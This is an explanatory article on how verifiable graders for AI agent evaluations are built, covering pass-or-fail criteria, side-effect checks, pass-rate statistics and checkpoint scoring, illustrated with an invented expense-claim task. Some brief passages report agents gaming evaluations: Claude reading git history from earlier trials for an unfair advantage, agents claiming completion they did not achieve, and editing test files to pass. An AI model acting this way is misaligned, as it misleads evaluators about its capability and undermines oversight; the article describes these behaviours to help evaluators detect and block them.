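# Verifiable graders for AI agent evaluations: pass-or-fail criteria and step-level deterministic checks

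## What an agent evaluation measures and what a grader decides

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system, to work over many steps towards a goal that a person has set. An agent evaluation tests how well it does this. The evaluators put the agent into a controlled copy of a software environment, give it a task and let it run. A grader then scores the result. A verifiable grader is a program that inspects what the agent did to its environment and determines by fixed rules whether the agent completed the task and, in some designs, how much of it the agent completed.

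AI developers, companies that deploy AI systems, and outside assessors all run such tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to evaluation practices in January 2026. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations from its best-practice document. Many of the same practices apply to agent evaluations, but these also raise questions about the reliability of the agent, the software around the model, and the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which the agent runs).

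### How it differs from a question-and-answer test

The older way to test a language model is to ask it questions. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the model picks an option for each question and a script counts how many match the answer key. Each question takes one prompt and one response, and the model produces only its answer.

According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent calls tools over many turns and modifies its environment as it goes, so an early mistake can spread and compound. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. One task is to claim back the costs of a conference trip. The rules are in a policy document, the receipts in an email inbox, the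 matching charges in a bank account, and the employee number only in an earlier expense report. One agent took 493 steps across five applications to file the claim. In some tasks, the environment also changes while the agent works, for instance when a new email arrives that makes an earlier decision wrong.

That agent did much of its reading by clicking through the inbox and the bank's website. For the same task, the agent in *CUAWright* (2026) wrote two small programs and called them 13 times. One used 18 lines to open an e-mail by its subject, and the other used 12 lines to search the bank's transactions. Both approaches are sensible ways to gather the evidence for a claim, and a marking scheme that required one would fail an agent that used the other. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) add in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that open-ended computer tasks often have several valid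 outcomes as well as several valid paths.

A good score on a question-and-answer test is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well a model will work as an agent. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists ways in which a model can do well on a static benchmark and still fail at agent work, such as leaving out a necessary tool call or drifting from the policy it was supposed to follow. Agent work is also harder to grade. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, attribute this to a complex set-up, which includes an environment and tools as well as an instruction, and to an unstructured outcome. The grader has to identify a correct result from database rows, files and settings that the agent may have arranged in a way nobody foresaw, whereas marking a multiple-choice exam only requires comparing letters.

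### One trial, from set-up to score

In an invented example, an agent must file an employee's travel expense claim from a folder of four receipts: a hotel for $129.50, a train ticket for $84.00, a taxi for $32.00, and a second copy of the taxi receipt. The agent must claim the three valid receipts, which total $245.50, address the claim to the approver named in the instruction, and submit it. Nothing else in the expense system may change. An agent that overlooks the duplicate will claim $277.50. Real benchmarks include similar work, such as the conference trip in *OSWorld 2.0* and the expense tasks in *WorkArena++* (2024), a benchmark of office work. One *WorkArena++* task requires the agent to delete expenses with duplicate descriptions and keep the most expensive entry.

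The expense claim is a task, which consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a success criterion. A trial is one attempt at the task by an agent. Agents behave differently between trials, so evaluators usually run several for each task. The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent and calls the grader.

A trial begins when the harness starts a fresh copy of the expense system and loads the employee's account, older claims and the four receipts. The copy has to be fresh because traces of earlier trials can help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of changes to a code project) from previous trials. The harness then passes the instruction and the tools to the agent. The agent opens the receipts, spots the duplicate or misses it, creates a claim, enters the lines, picks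 an approver and presses the submit button. While the agent works, the harness records every message, tool call and result, and this record is the trajectory.

The grader of this task works mainly from the environment state, which consists of the files, databases, services and records as they stand at a given moment. This matters most at the end of a trial, when the agent may report that it has filed the claim even if it has not. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the expense claim, the grader fetches the new claim from the database, checks its receipts, total, approver and status, compares the rest of the system with a copy from before the trial, and returns 1 or 0. The harness stores the verdict, discards the environment and starts the next trial.

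Many writers also use "harness" for the software that lets a model act as an agent, which others call a scaffold. As Anthropic notes, an agent evaluation tests the model and this software together, so the same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that a score shows only whether the grader awarded credit. An agent that makes up a figure that happens to be right gets the same score as one that worked it out. An agent that passes once in five attempts gets the same score on that attempt as one that passes every time. Dong and colleagues describe the score as the output of a pipeline, in which faults can enter when people construct the task, the harness records the trajectory, the grader scores it, or someone reports the totals. Anyone who reads a score as a fact about the agent needs to know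 that those stages worked.

### What the score covers and who computes it

What a score covers is a separate choice from who computes it, though discussions of grading tend to conflate the two. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is organised around a similar distinction between what to evaluate and how to evaluate it.

For the expense claim, the evaluators could score only the final result, with a 1 if the claim is correct, complete and submitted and a 0 otherwise. They could also give partial credit for leaving out the duplicate, getting the total right and choosing the right approver. Either kind of scoring can be done by a program or by a judge model, which is a language model that the evaluators ask to grade another model's work. A program can look up the total in the database, while a judge model can read the trajectory or a screenshot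 of the finished claim and give a verdict. Partial credit in a benchmark therefore doesn't imply that a judge model did the grading. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 separately scored checks per task, yet judge models account for only 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task.

Benchmarks that score anything finer than the whole attempt are still uncommon. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) sorted 44 agent benchmarks from February 2023 to February 2026 by whether they evaluate single turns, milestones or entire trajectories, and reported a severe scarcity of the fine-grained kinds. The survey is small and, by its own description, incomplete, and it excludes safety benchmarks.

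A well-built program returns the same verdict every time on the same evidence, which a judge model may fail to do. This consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls a deterministic grader's agreement with itself trivial, and no evidence of validity if the underlying signal is distorted. For example, an expense grader whose author forgot to check the approver will consistently accept claims addressed to the wrong person.

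### Task validity and outcome validity

Between the capability that evaluators care about and the score that they read off, there are two links, and Zhu and colleagues gave them the names that much of the later literature on agent benchmarks uses. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Together they make a chain:

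capability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing score

Each double arrow can fail in either direction. Suppose the evaluators want to know whether an agent can handle receipts and expense rules. If the environment's builders forgot to delete the finished claim they had made while testing it, an agent can copy that claim and submit it without reading a single receipt, so the task has a shortcut. If the named approver is missing from the system's list of approvers, no agent can address the claim correctly, so the task is impossible. Both are failures of task validity, and both would remain even with a perfect grader.

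Failures of outcome validity occur in the grader. A grader that checks the total and the approver but not the status will pass a claim that the agent left as a draft. A grader that looks for the exact word "Taxi" in the description will fail an agent that wrote "Cab", even though the instruction didn't specify which word to use. Separating the two kinds of validity is useful because task validity problems are fixed in the environment and the instruction, while outcome validity problems are fixed in the grading code.

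The line between task validity and outcome validity is not always clear. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, some requests are deliberately impossible and the right response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues seem right to count this as a failure of both kinds of validity. They call it a failure of task validity because the idle agent passes without knowing the rules for airline tickets, and a breach of their outcome validity checks because an unchanged database is too trivial a state to prove success.

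The definition of outcome validity also assumes that people can tell, without consulting the grader, whether the agent did the task. Anthropic's working test is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict. If two accountants disagree on whether a claim that lists the taxi under "other costs" is acceptable, the problem is in the instruction, and changing the grading code can't fix it.

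### False passes and false fails

Where such an independent answer exists, the grader's verdict either matches it or does not, which gives four cases.

| | The grader returns a pass | The grader returns a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The agent did the task** | Correct pass: the right approver has a submitted claim for $245.50, and nothing else has changed | False fail: the claim is the same, but the grader wanted the word "Taxi" and the agent wrote "Cab" |
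| **The agent did not do the task** | False pass: the claim is still a draft, and the grader does not check the status | Correct fail: the claim is for $277.50, because it includes the duplicate |

A false pass can occur without any trickery. The agent in the table may have forgotten to press the button. NIST likewise says of cheating on evaluations that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution goes against the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood or should have understood that intent.

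Impossible tasks fit the table less well. If the approver is missing from the list, there is no correct claim, so the grader's fail is accurate, but it is not evidence against the agent. Dong and colleagues therefore kept a separate category for broken tasks when they re-examined 150 trials that five benchmarks had recorded as fails. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, a figure that includes both broken tasks and good work that was rejected.

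The two errors pull a pass rate in opposite directions, and how far they pull it depends on how good the agent is. Let *p* be the share of trials in which the agent really does the task, *a* the share of undone tasks that the grader passes, and *b* the share of properly done tasks that it fails. The measured pass rate is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose the false-pass rate *a* is 5% and the false-fail rate *b* is 10%. An agent that does the task in 40% of trials gets a measured rate of 39%, which is close to its true rate only because the wrong verdicts, seven in every hundred, nearly cancel out. An agent that does the task in 2% of trials gets 6.7%, more than three times its true rate. An agent that does it in 95% of trials gets about 86%, and even a flawless agent would get only 90%. False passes therefore distort results most on tasks that agents rarely complete, where nearly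 every trial is a failure and even a low false-pass rate can produce most of the apparent successes. False fails distort results most on tasks that agents almost always complete, where they can be mistaken for a limit of the model.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, so a false pass overstates the model's ability and a false fail understates it. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in task set-up and grading can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Which of the two errors is worse depends on the use. A company that wants an agent for its accounts department should worry more about false passes, since it may end up with one that leaves claims as drafts. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack should worry more about false fails, because they may mistake a grader's error for the model's inability, and a stricter grader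 can make that more likely. Loopholes in tasks also distort comparisons between models. NIST points out that the scoring then in effect penalises models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions.

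## Pass-or-fail criteria on the final state

A binary success criterion is a rule that returns only a 1 or a 0, like the one outlined for the expense claim. In most benchmarks, the rule checks only the environment's final state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to broaden agent benchmarks, points out that such a check ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

What the grader reads depends on what the task leaves behind, which may be code, database records, a written answer or a number.

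### Test suites run on submitted code

For programming tasks, the obvious check is to run the program. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report or request and the whole codebase, and returns a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the task's tests. It returns a pass only if the patch applies and every test succeeds.

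*Longtail-SWE* (2026), which takes the design to less common programming languages, distinguishes two kinds of test by running them on the old code and again after the fix that the project's developers accepted. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so it shows that the problem is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, so an agent that makes it fail has broken something that used to work. Every task in SWE-bench has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues discarded candidate tasks without a fail-to-pass test, since an agent could have passed them without changing the code.

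*Longtail-SWE* grades each patch in a fresh container (a sealed copy of the software environment) and discards the agent's edits to the test files, which blocks one simple way of cheating. Tests also need to be fair to solutions that differ from the original. A test calls a function by its name, so a correct patch that uses another name will fail. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) therefore state the expected class and function names in the task where they matter. They also ran the tests on the reference solution several times and dropped any task with inconsistent results.

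Terminal-Bench applies the method to command-line work, such as configuring a system or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each of the benchmark's 89 tasks as having an instruction, a container, a test suite and a working solution. A test can check the state of the machine, for example whether a file exists and has certain contents. *TerminalWorld* (2026) has 1,530 similar tasks, and its pipeline derives such checks from the changes that each task's reference solution makes to the container.

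### Comparison with a target database

Customer service and office work leave records behind. In τ-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) have an agent serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, using tools that read and write a database. The author of each task writes down the correct changes in advance. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traces how the grader uses them. It takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it, resets the database, replays the correct actions and compares the result with the fingerprint. A second check looks for required strings in the agent's messages to the customer. The reward is the product of the two:

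*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The customer may be able to do only the return or the exchange, and asks how much each would save. The agent passes, with a reward of 1, if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could break the shop's policy by processing the return before the customer confirms it, and the final database would be the same.

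Replaying the solution can also corrupt later checks, because Chen found that the grader never restores the database afterwards. This does no harm in the benchmark's own runner, which has already scored the trial by then. Chen's harness, however, scored each trial separately after the session ended, so it mistook the reference solution's state for the agent's. Correcting this over 4,320 trials cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Anyone who adds a check after the official one needs to save the agent's final state first.

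### Checks for unwanted side effects

In a successful trial, the agent makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes these requirements with two terms from the theory of program specification. The postcondition requires the requested records and values to exist, and the frame condition restricts all other changes. Comparing the whole database with a target checks both conditions. A grader made of separate assertions needs explicit checks for the frame condition, and these can easily miss some unwanted changes.

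AppWorld, for example, has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, and according to *ProST* (2025) its grader checks the final database against several hand-written assertions. One task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, creating a fourth, the grader still returned a pass. Its tests matched each new request to an expected share by recipient, so the duplicate merged with the original, and no test counted the requests. Across 48 tasks, Abrich confirmed six such passes, from two task templates. With one count assertion added per template, the grader rejected all six and still accepted the correct runs.

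The same grader rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had removed work or changed a value. This contrast partly reflects his choice of edits, which he designed after reading the grading code. The audit shows that the gaps exist but doesn't estimate how often they affect agents' grades.

A more general remedy is to treat every unexplained change as a failure. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The harness copies the database tables before and after the trial and computes which records the agent added, deleted or changed. Each assertion gives the type of change, the table, the required field values and the expected number of records. Every change must either match an assertion or involve only fields on an explicit list of exceptions, such as the time of the last update. They write the verdict on a task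 as

Pass = clean × [all assertions hold]

where "clean" is 1 if nothing unexplained changed and 0 otherwise. They also fault τ-bench for not checking whether the agent changed unrelated records. That is hard to square with the description by Yao and colleagues, in which the final database has to be identical to the target.

The comparison can only detect changes in the state it covers. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers access rights, settings and retention periods as well as the data, since an agent can do lasting damage without changing any rows. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older desktop software, checks files and application state alongside database rows. For the expense claim, a sensible snapshot would include older claims, the employee's bank details and the list of approvers.

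A check can also fail because of where its evidence is stored. In WorkArena, the benchmark that *WorkArena++* extends, a script in the web page sets a flag if the agent edits a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the grader once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. In a later test, a repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra edit and accepted all 12 correct ones.

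### Answers, secret strings and thresholds

Some tasks end in an answer, such as how much an employee claimed last year. The grader compares the answer with a stored one, usually after normalising both to remove differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, currency signs and spaces. Zhu and colleagues list requirements for this comparison. A whole-string match should accept equivalent expressions and ignore redundant words. A substring match, which checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply, has to handle negation, or it will accept "the total is not $245.50". It should also reject replies that list every possible answer. Stating the required format in the instruction makes the comparison much easier, and Zhu and colleagues count failure to follow a stated format as a real failure.

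Security tasks often require the agent to find a secret string. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluators hide this string, called the flag, where the agent should be able to reach it only by breaking in. The grader then compares the string the agent submits with the hidden one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses results from 71 such tasks. The agent can use any method of attack, and passing by guessing is nearly impossible. However, the check depends on where the flag is hidden, because an agent that finds it in a forgotten configuration file passes without attacking anything.

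For numbers, the check may be a limit. In an example from Anthropic, a customer service agent passes only if the refund is $100 or less. Where the agent has to calculate or measure something, two correct methods may differ in the last digits, so the grader accepts any value *x* that lies within a tolerance *t* of the reference value *x*₀:

|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *t*

The tolerance should be larger than the differences between the results of correct methods and smaller than the effect of the mistakes the task is meant to catch. In the expense claim, the duplicate taxi receipt raises the total by 13%. A grader with a tolerance of 15% would therefore accept $277.50, and the task would no longer test whether the agent noticed the duplicate. Amounts in whole cents need no tolerance.

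### The criterion as a conjunction

All these checks have the same logical form. A binary criterion is a conjunction: a list of assertions joined by "and", so that one false assertion makes the verdict 0. For the expense claim it could look like this:

```
before = snapshot(expense_system)
run(agent)
after  = snapshot(expense_system)

added, deleted, modified = diff(before, after,
                                ignore = [timestamps, login_log])
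claims = records in added that belong to the table "claims"

pass = count(claims) == 1
   and claims[0].employee    == task.employee
   and claims[0].approver    == task.approver
   and claims[0].status      == "submitted"
   and claims[0].receipts in [{hotel, train, taxi_copy_1},
                              {hotel, train, taxi_copy_2}]
   and claims[0].total_cents == 24550
   and added    == claims + lines_of(claims[0])
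   and deleted  == []
   and modified == []

return 1 if pass else 0
```

The last three assertions form the frame condition, which requires that no other record changed. They are also the most likely to fail a correct trial. For example, if the system notifies the approver whenever someone submits a claim, the notification is an added record, and this grader would fail every correct trial until its author allowed for it. The count in the first assertion catches an agent that submits the same claim twice.

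*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows such as expense requests, grades all 507 cases mainly by comparing the final records with a target state. Its grader reports differences field by field and rejects duplicates and changes to unrelated objects. Further checks cover requirements that can't be verified from the database.

Adding an assertion can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. A longer list therefore removes false passes but risks adding false fails. If ten assertions each wrongly reject 1% of correct trials, and do so independently, together they reject almost 10% of them.

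### One acceptable end state or several

The pseudocode accepts two sets of receipts because the folder contains two copies of the taxi receipt and the instruction doesn't say which to attach. A grader with one fixed target would fail half of the agents that picked a copy at random.

Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by writing tasks that have only one correct result, so grading is a plain comparison. If a customer's instructions leave out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one in each trial, and the final database will vary. To prevent this, they repeatedly ran each task, read the trajectory and tightened the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected every one with few or no successes.

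Even careful annotators can miss a solution. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one.

Zhu and colleagues ask for a target that includes every state an agent could reach by succeeding. Developers can list these states when there are two or three, as with the taxi receipts. When there are many, it is better to check relations between records. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, has a task in which agents allocate housing. A different allocation is acceptable if the handover record names the same unit, but not if it still names the old one. To test the grader, its developers built six altered results for each of 12 tasks, some legal and some inconsistent, and fixed the expected verdict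 for each. In the 36 business cases, every verdict on an individual goal matched the expected one, though 12 tasks are a small sample. A grader like this takes more work to write, but it allows realistic tasks in which people would reasonably make different choices.

### Tasks whose right answer is to refuse

An agent that does nothing passes tasks where the correct response is to refuse, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, because refusing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

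One response is to leave out tasks that an agent can pass without changing anything. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) keeps an AppWorld task only if its grader names records that should change or requires at least one change. That suits a study of how agents affect their environment, but excluding tasks that call for refusal from every evaluation would reward agents that never refuse. Anthropic recommends balanced task sets that include both cases where a behaviour is right and cases where it is wrong.

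The better solution is usually to have the agent record its refusal. Suppose the deadline for the expense claim has passed. The instruction can tell the agent to record a reason whenever it doesn't file a claim, and the grader can then check that the reason is "late" and the claims table is unchanged. An agent that does nothing fails this check. To catch an agent that records "late" every time, the evaluation can include an otherwise identical task in which the deadline is still a week away.

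### Pass rate and standard error

The pass rate is the share of trials that pass. If an agent attempts each of *n* tasks once and passes a share *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 20 passes in 100 tasks, the pass rate is 20% and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 12% to 28%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

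Sampling error is often large enough to leave a ranking uncertain. In Deng and colleagues' 2025 results, the three highest-scoring models resolved 43.6%, 42.7% and 41.8% of 731 tasks. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the percentages alone don't show which model was best. Comparing the models task by task can be more precise because it removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

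The formula is valid only if the tasks are independent, but benchmark authors often make several tasks from one template. In Abrich's audit, tasks were grouped by template, and all the variants in a group got the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups. He warns against counting them as separate evidence. If 100 tasks come from 25 templates and the four variants of each always pass or fail together, the standard error is 8 points instead of 4.

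Repeated trials of the same task aren't independent. They reduce the noise from the agent's variability, but not from the choice of tasks. Pysklo and colleagues ran three trials per task in each condition and used a Bayesian bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty at the level of tasks. They gave every task a random weight and recalculated the score, repeated this 10,000 times, and reported the range that held 95% of the results.

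Readers also need to know how many submissions each trial allowed. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 times and counted a trial as a success if any submission was correct. This raised the success rate by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with counting only the first submission.

### At least one success, or success every time

A pass rate of 60% could be good or bad, depending on whether someone can try again. Two further statistics separate these cases. For a task that the agent passes with probability *p* in each independent trial,

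pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all of them do. For a task with a success rate of 0.6:

| *k* | pass@k | pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.017 |

Pass@k measures whether the agent can find a solution in *k* tries. It suits a programmer who can run the tests on four patches and keep one that works, but it is less useful where nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. For an accounts department that files a claim once and expects it to be right, pass^k matters more because it measures whether the agent succeeds every time.

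In practice *p* is unknown, and the evaluators have *c* passes in *n* trials of a task. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The second formula is the share of all groups of *k* trials in which every trial passes. With six passes in ten trials and *k* = 4, it gives 15/210, or 0.071. Raising 6/10 to the fourth power gives 0.130, but that shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

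Evaluators calculate both statistics for each task and then average over tasks. Averaging the pass rates first would give different results. If an agent always passes one task and passes another 20% of the time, its average pass rate is 60%, but its pass^4 is 0.50 rather than 0.13, and its pass@4 is 0.80 rather than 0.97. Real results look more like this example than like the table. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks in a single trial and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had a success rate of 61%, pass^8 would have been 2%. GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

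### A clear verdict that can carry little information

The main strength of a binary criterion is that its meaning is clear. A pass rate of 20% means that the agent finished a fifth of the tasks, as far as the grader can detect, and readers don't need to know how the evaluators weighted the parts of each task. Partial work is also unlikely to pass. An agent that leaves out the duplicate and gets the total right but never submits the claim scores 0, which is fair because the employee doesn't get the money.

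A pass-or-fail grade provides little information when nearly every trial fails. A trial with an even chance of passing yields one bit of information, while a trial with a 1% chance yields about 0.08 bits on average. In the original SWE-bench results, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks (about 45) and ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17% (about 4). The grader gave every other attempt the same 0, whether the patch was one line short of correct or nonsense.

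When an agent passes no tasks, the standard error formula gives zero, which understates the uncertainty. An agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail all of 100 independent tasks about 5% of the time. The task may also be at fault. Anthropic says that when a frontier model never passes a task over many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether a task is impossible or the agent did everything except press the submit button. They have to read the trajectories or score parts of the task separately.

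## How intermediate checkpoints are built and scored

A checkpoint is a deterministic, separately scored check on one part of a task. Unlike a binary criterion, a partial score adds up the checkpoints a trial passes, so an agent that prepares a whole expense claim but doesn't submit it scores higher than one that never starts. AgentBoard, a benchmark published in 2024, used an early form of this measure called the progress rate.

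Partial scores became more useful as tasks grew longer. The first version of OSWorld graded tasks pass or fail, and its median task took a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* describes pass-or-fail grading as too coarse for its much longer tasks.

### Dividing the task and adding up the parts

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 command-line tasks into a small set of subtasks. The tasks range from repairing a climate-data program to playing chess. When the trial ends, the grader runs inside the container and gives each subtask *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1. The partial score is the weighted average

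*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of subtask *k* and can't be negative. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps *R* between 0 and 1. All weights are equal by default, and the final goal gets a higher one where the task needs it.

The expense claim divides naturally into five checkpoints. With equal weights, each is worth 0.2.

| Checkpoint | Complete claim, never submitted | Empty claim, submitted |
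| --- | --- | --- |
| A new claim exists for the employee | 1 | 1 |
| It has the right receipts | 0 or 1: here 1 | 0 |
| Its total is $245.50 | 1 | 0 |
| It names the right approver | 1 | 1 |
| Its status is "submitted" | 0 | 1 |
| **Partial score** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The score of 0.8 is reasonable because someone could finish the job with one click. The empty claim scores 0.6 although it is worthless. It has no receipts, so the employee gets no money and the approver has to send it back. A claim that includes the duplicate taxi receipt also scores 0.6 because it fails the same two checks. The agent loses points twice for that one mistake, since the wrong receipts produce the wrong total.

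The number of checks for each requirement implicitly sets its weight in the score. If the grader's author splits the receipts check into separate checks for the hotel, train and taxi, there are seven equal checks instead of five, and receipts make up 43% of the score instead of 20%. The new checks would also accept the duplicate unless one of them rejected extra receipts.

A good checkpoint marks a result that matters. "The agent opened the receipts folder" is a poor checkpoint because an agent can open the folder and read nothing, or read the files with a script and never open it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports checking that credit went to meaningful progress and not to shallow intermediate states. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistance by Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, requires each check to do more than find a keyword, for example by computing a concrete value or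 verifying a real change of state.

Checkpoints can also come from templates. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses 181 task templates for a simulated office, including one for auditing transactions. A random seed sets details such as names, file paths and figures, and the template uses them to generate an instruction, checkpoints and the clues the agent has to find. An expense template could draw new receipt amounts for every trial and calculate the expected total from them, so memorising an answer such as $245.50 would not help the agent.

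### Binary, continuous and repeated checks

A binary checkpoint returns 0 or 1. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, these checkpoints test whether all unit tests pass, a service responds on the expected port, or the experiment scripts run without errors.

A continuous checkpoint can return anything in between. When the agent has to reproduce a published measurement, for example, it gets full credit if its result is within a tolerance of the reference, and the credit falls linearly to 0 as the error grows. If *e* is the error, *t* the tolerance and *m* the error at which credit runs out, the rule for errors between *t* and *m* is

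*r* = (*m* − *e*) / (*m* − *t*)

If the tolerance is 2% and the limit is 12%, a result that is 7% off earns 0.5. Another continuous check scores the share of held-out examples on which the agent's program gives the same answer as the reference.

This kind of credit suits quantities where a close answer is still useful, such as the speed-up of a program. It would be a poor fit for the expense total because, with no tolerance and a limit of 50%, a claim for $277.50 would earn 0.74 on that checkpoint even though it includes the duplicate receipt.

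Li and colleagues also use checks that combine results from many episodes within one trial. In a game, the score may be the share of levels in which the game's own success flag was set, or the average reward that the simulator reports. For the number puzzle 2048, the grader replays the agent's recorded moves in a fresh copy of the game, so it doesn't rely on a score left in the container. An office task scored this way could give the agent ten employees' folders and measure the share of correct claims, so eight out of ten would earn 0.8.

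These repetitions measure whether the agent can keep doing something, but they don't replace repeated trials. An agent that misreads the expense policy at the start may get all ten claims wrong for the same reason.

### Any order, or milestones in sequence

The five expense checks are unordered, so the agent can choose the approver before or after attaching the receipts. *OSWorld 2.0* also uses unordered checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. Its grader compares the final state with all of them, so agents that take different valid routes can all earn full credit.

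A milestone is a checkpoint that an agent must reach before it can reach the next one. Some tasks already have this structure. In one task by Li and colleagues, the agent tries to get as far as it can through a series of increasingly difficult Sokoban puzzles, which involve pushing boxes onto targets. ToolSandbox, a conversational test of tool use, also grades by milestones, as Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *ProCredit*.

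A simple way to score a sequence is to divide the number of milestones reached before the first miss by the total. If the expense checks had to be passed in the order of the table, the claim with the duplicate receipt would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, because counting would stop at the receipts check. The lower score better reflects the quality of the claim, and it shows where the trial first went wrong. But an otherwise correct claim sent to the wrong approver would get 0.6, and would get only 0.2 if the author had put the approver check second, even though the agent's work would be the same.

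Requiring steps in a fixed order is justified only where one step depends on another. A claim must exist before it can be submitted, for example, but the approver and the total don't depend on each other.

### When the grader reads the state

The simplest method is to score all the checkpoints after the trial ends. The trial runs without interruption, and the agent gets no credit for work it later destroyed. But this method misses any step that leaves no trace. If the agent had to warn an employee about a deadline in time to act, the final database may not show whether it did. In some cases, a timestamp on a stored message provides that evidence.

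*VibeLifeBench* checks the state repeatedly because its tasks depend on timing. Each of the 200 tasks simulates several weeks, with a median of 29 days divided into 24 stages. The simulated world changes between the agent's turns, sometimes without notice, such as when a flight is marked as delayed. After the events of each stage, the grader runs its checks against the state at that moment. The checks cover bookings, files, sent emails and the agent's replies, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

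The checks come in three tiers:

- Per-stage checks give credit for an action at the moment when it is due.
- Cross-stage checks cover constraints that apply throughout, such as a budget cap.
- Final checks examine the records and files that the agent leaves behind.

In a month-long version of the expense task, a per-stage check could require the agent to correct a draft by the end of the stage in which the hotel sent a new invoice. A cross-stage check could require total spending to stay below the travel budget, and a final check could require every claim to have the status "submitted". An agent that corrected the draft three weeks late would lose the per-stage credit even if the final records were correct.

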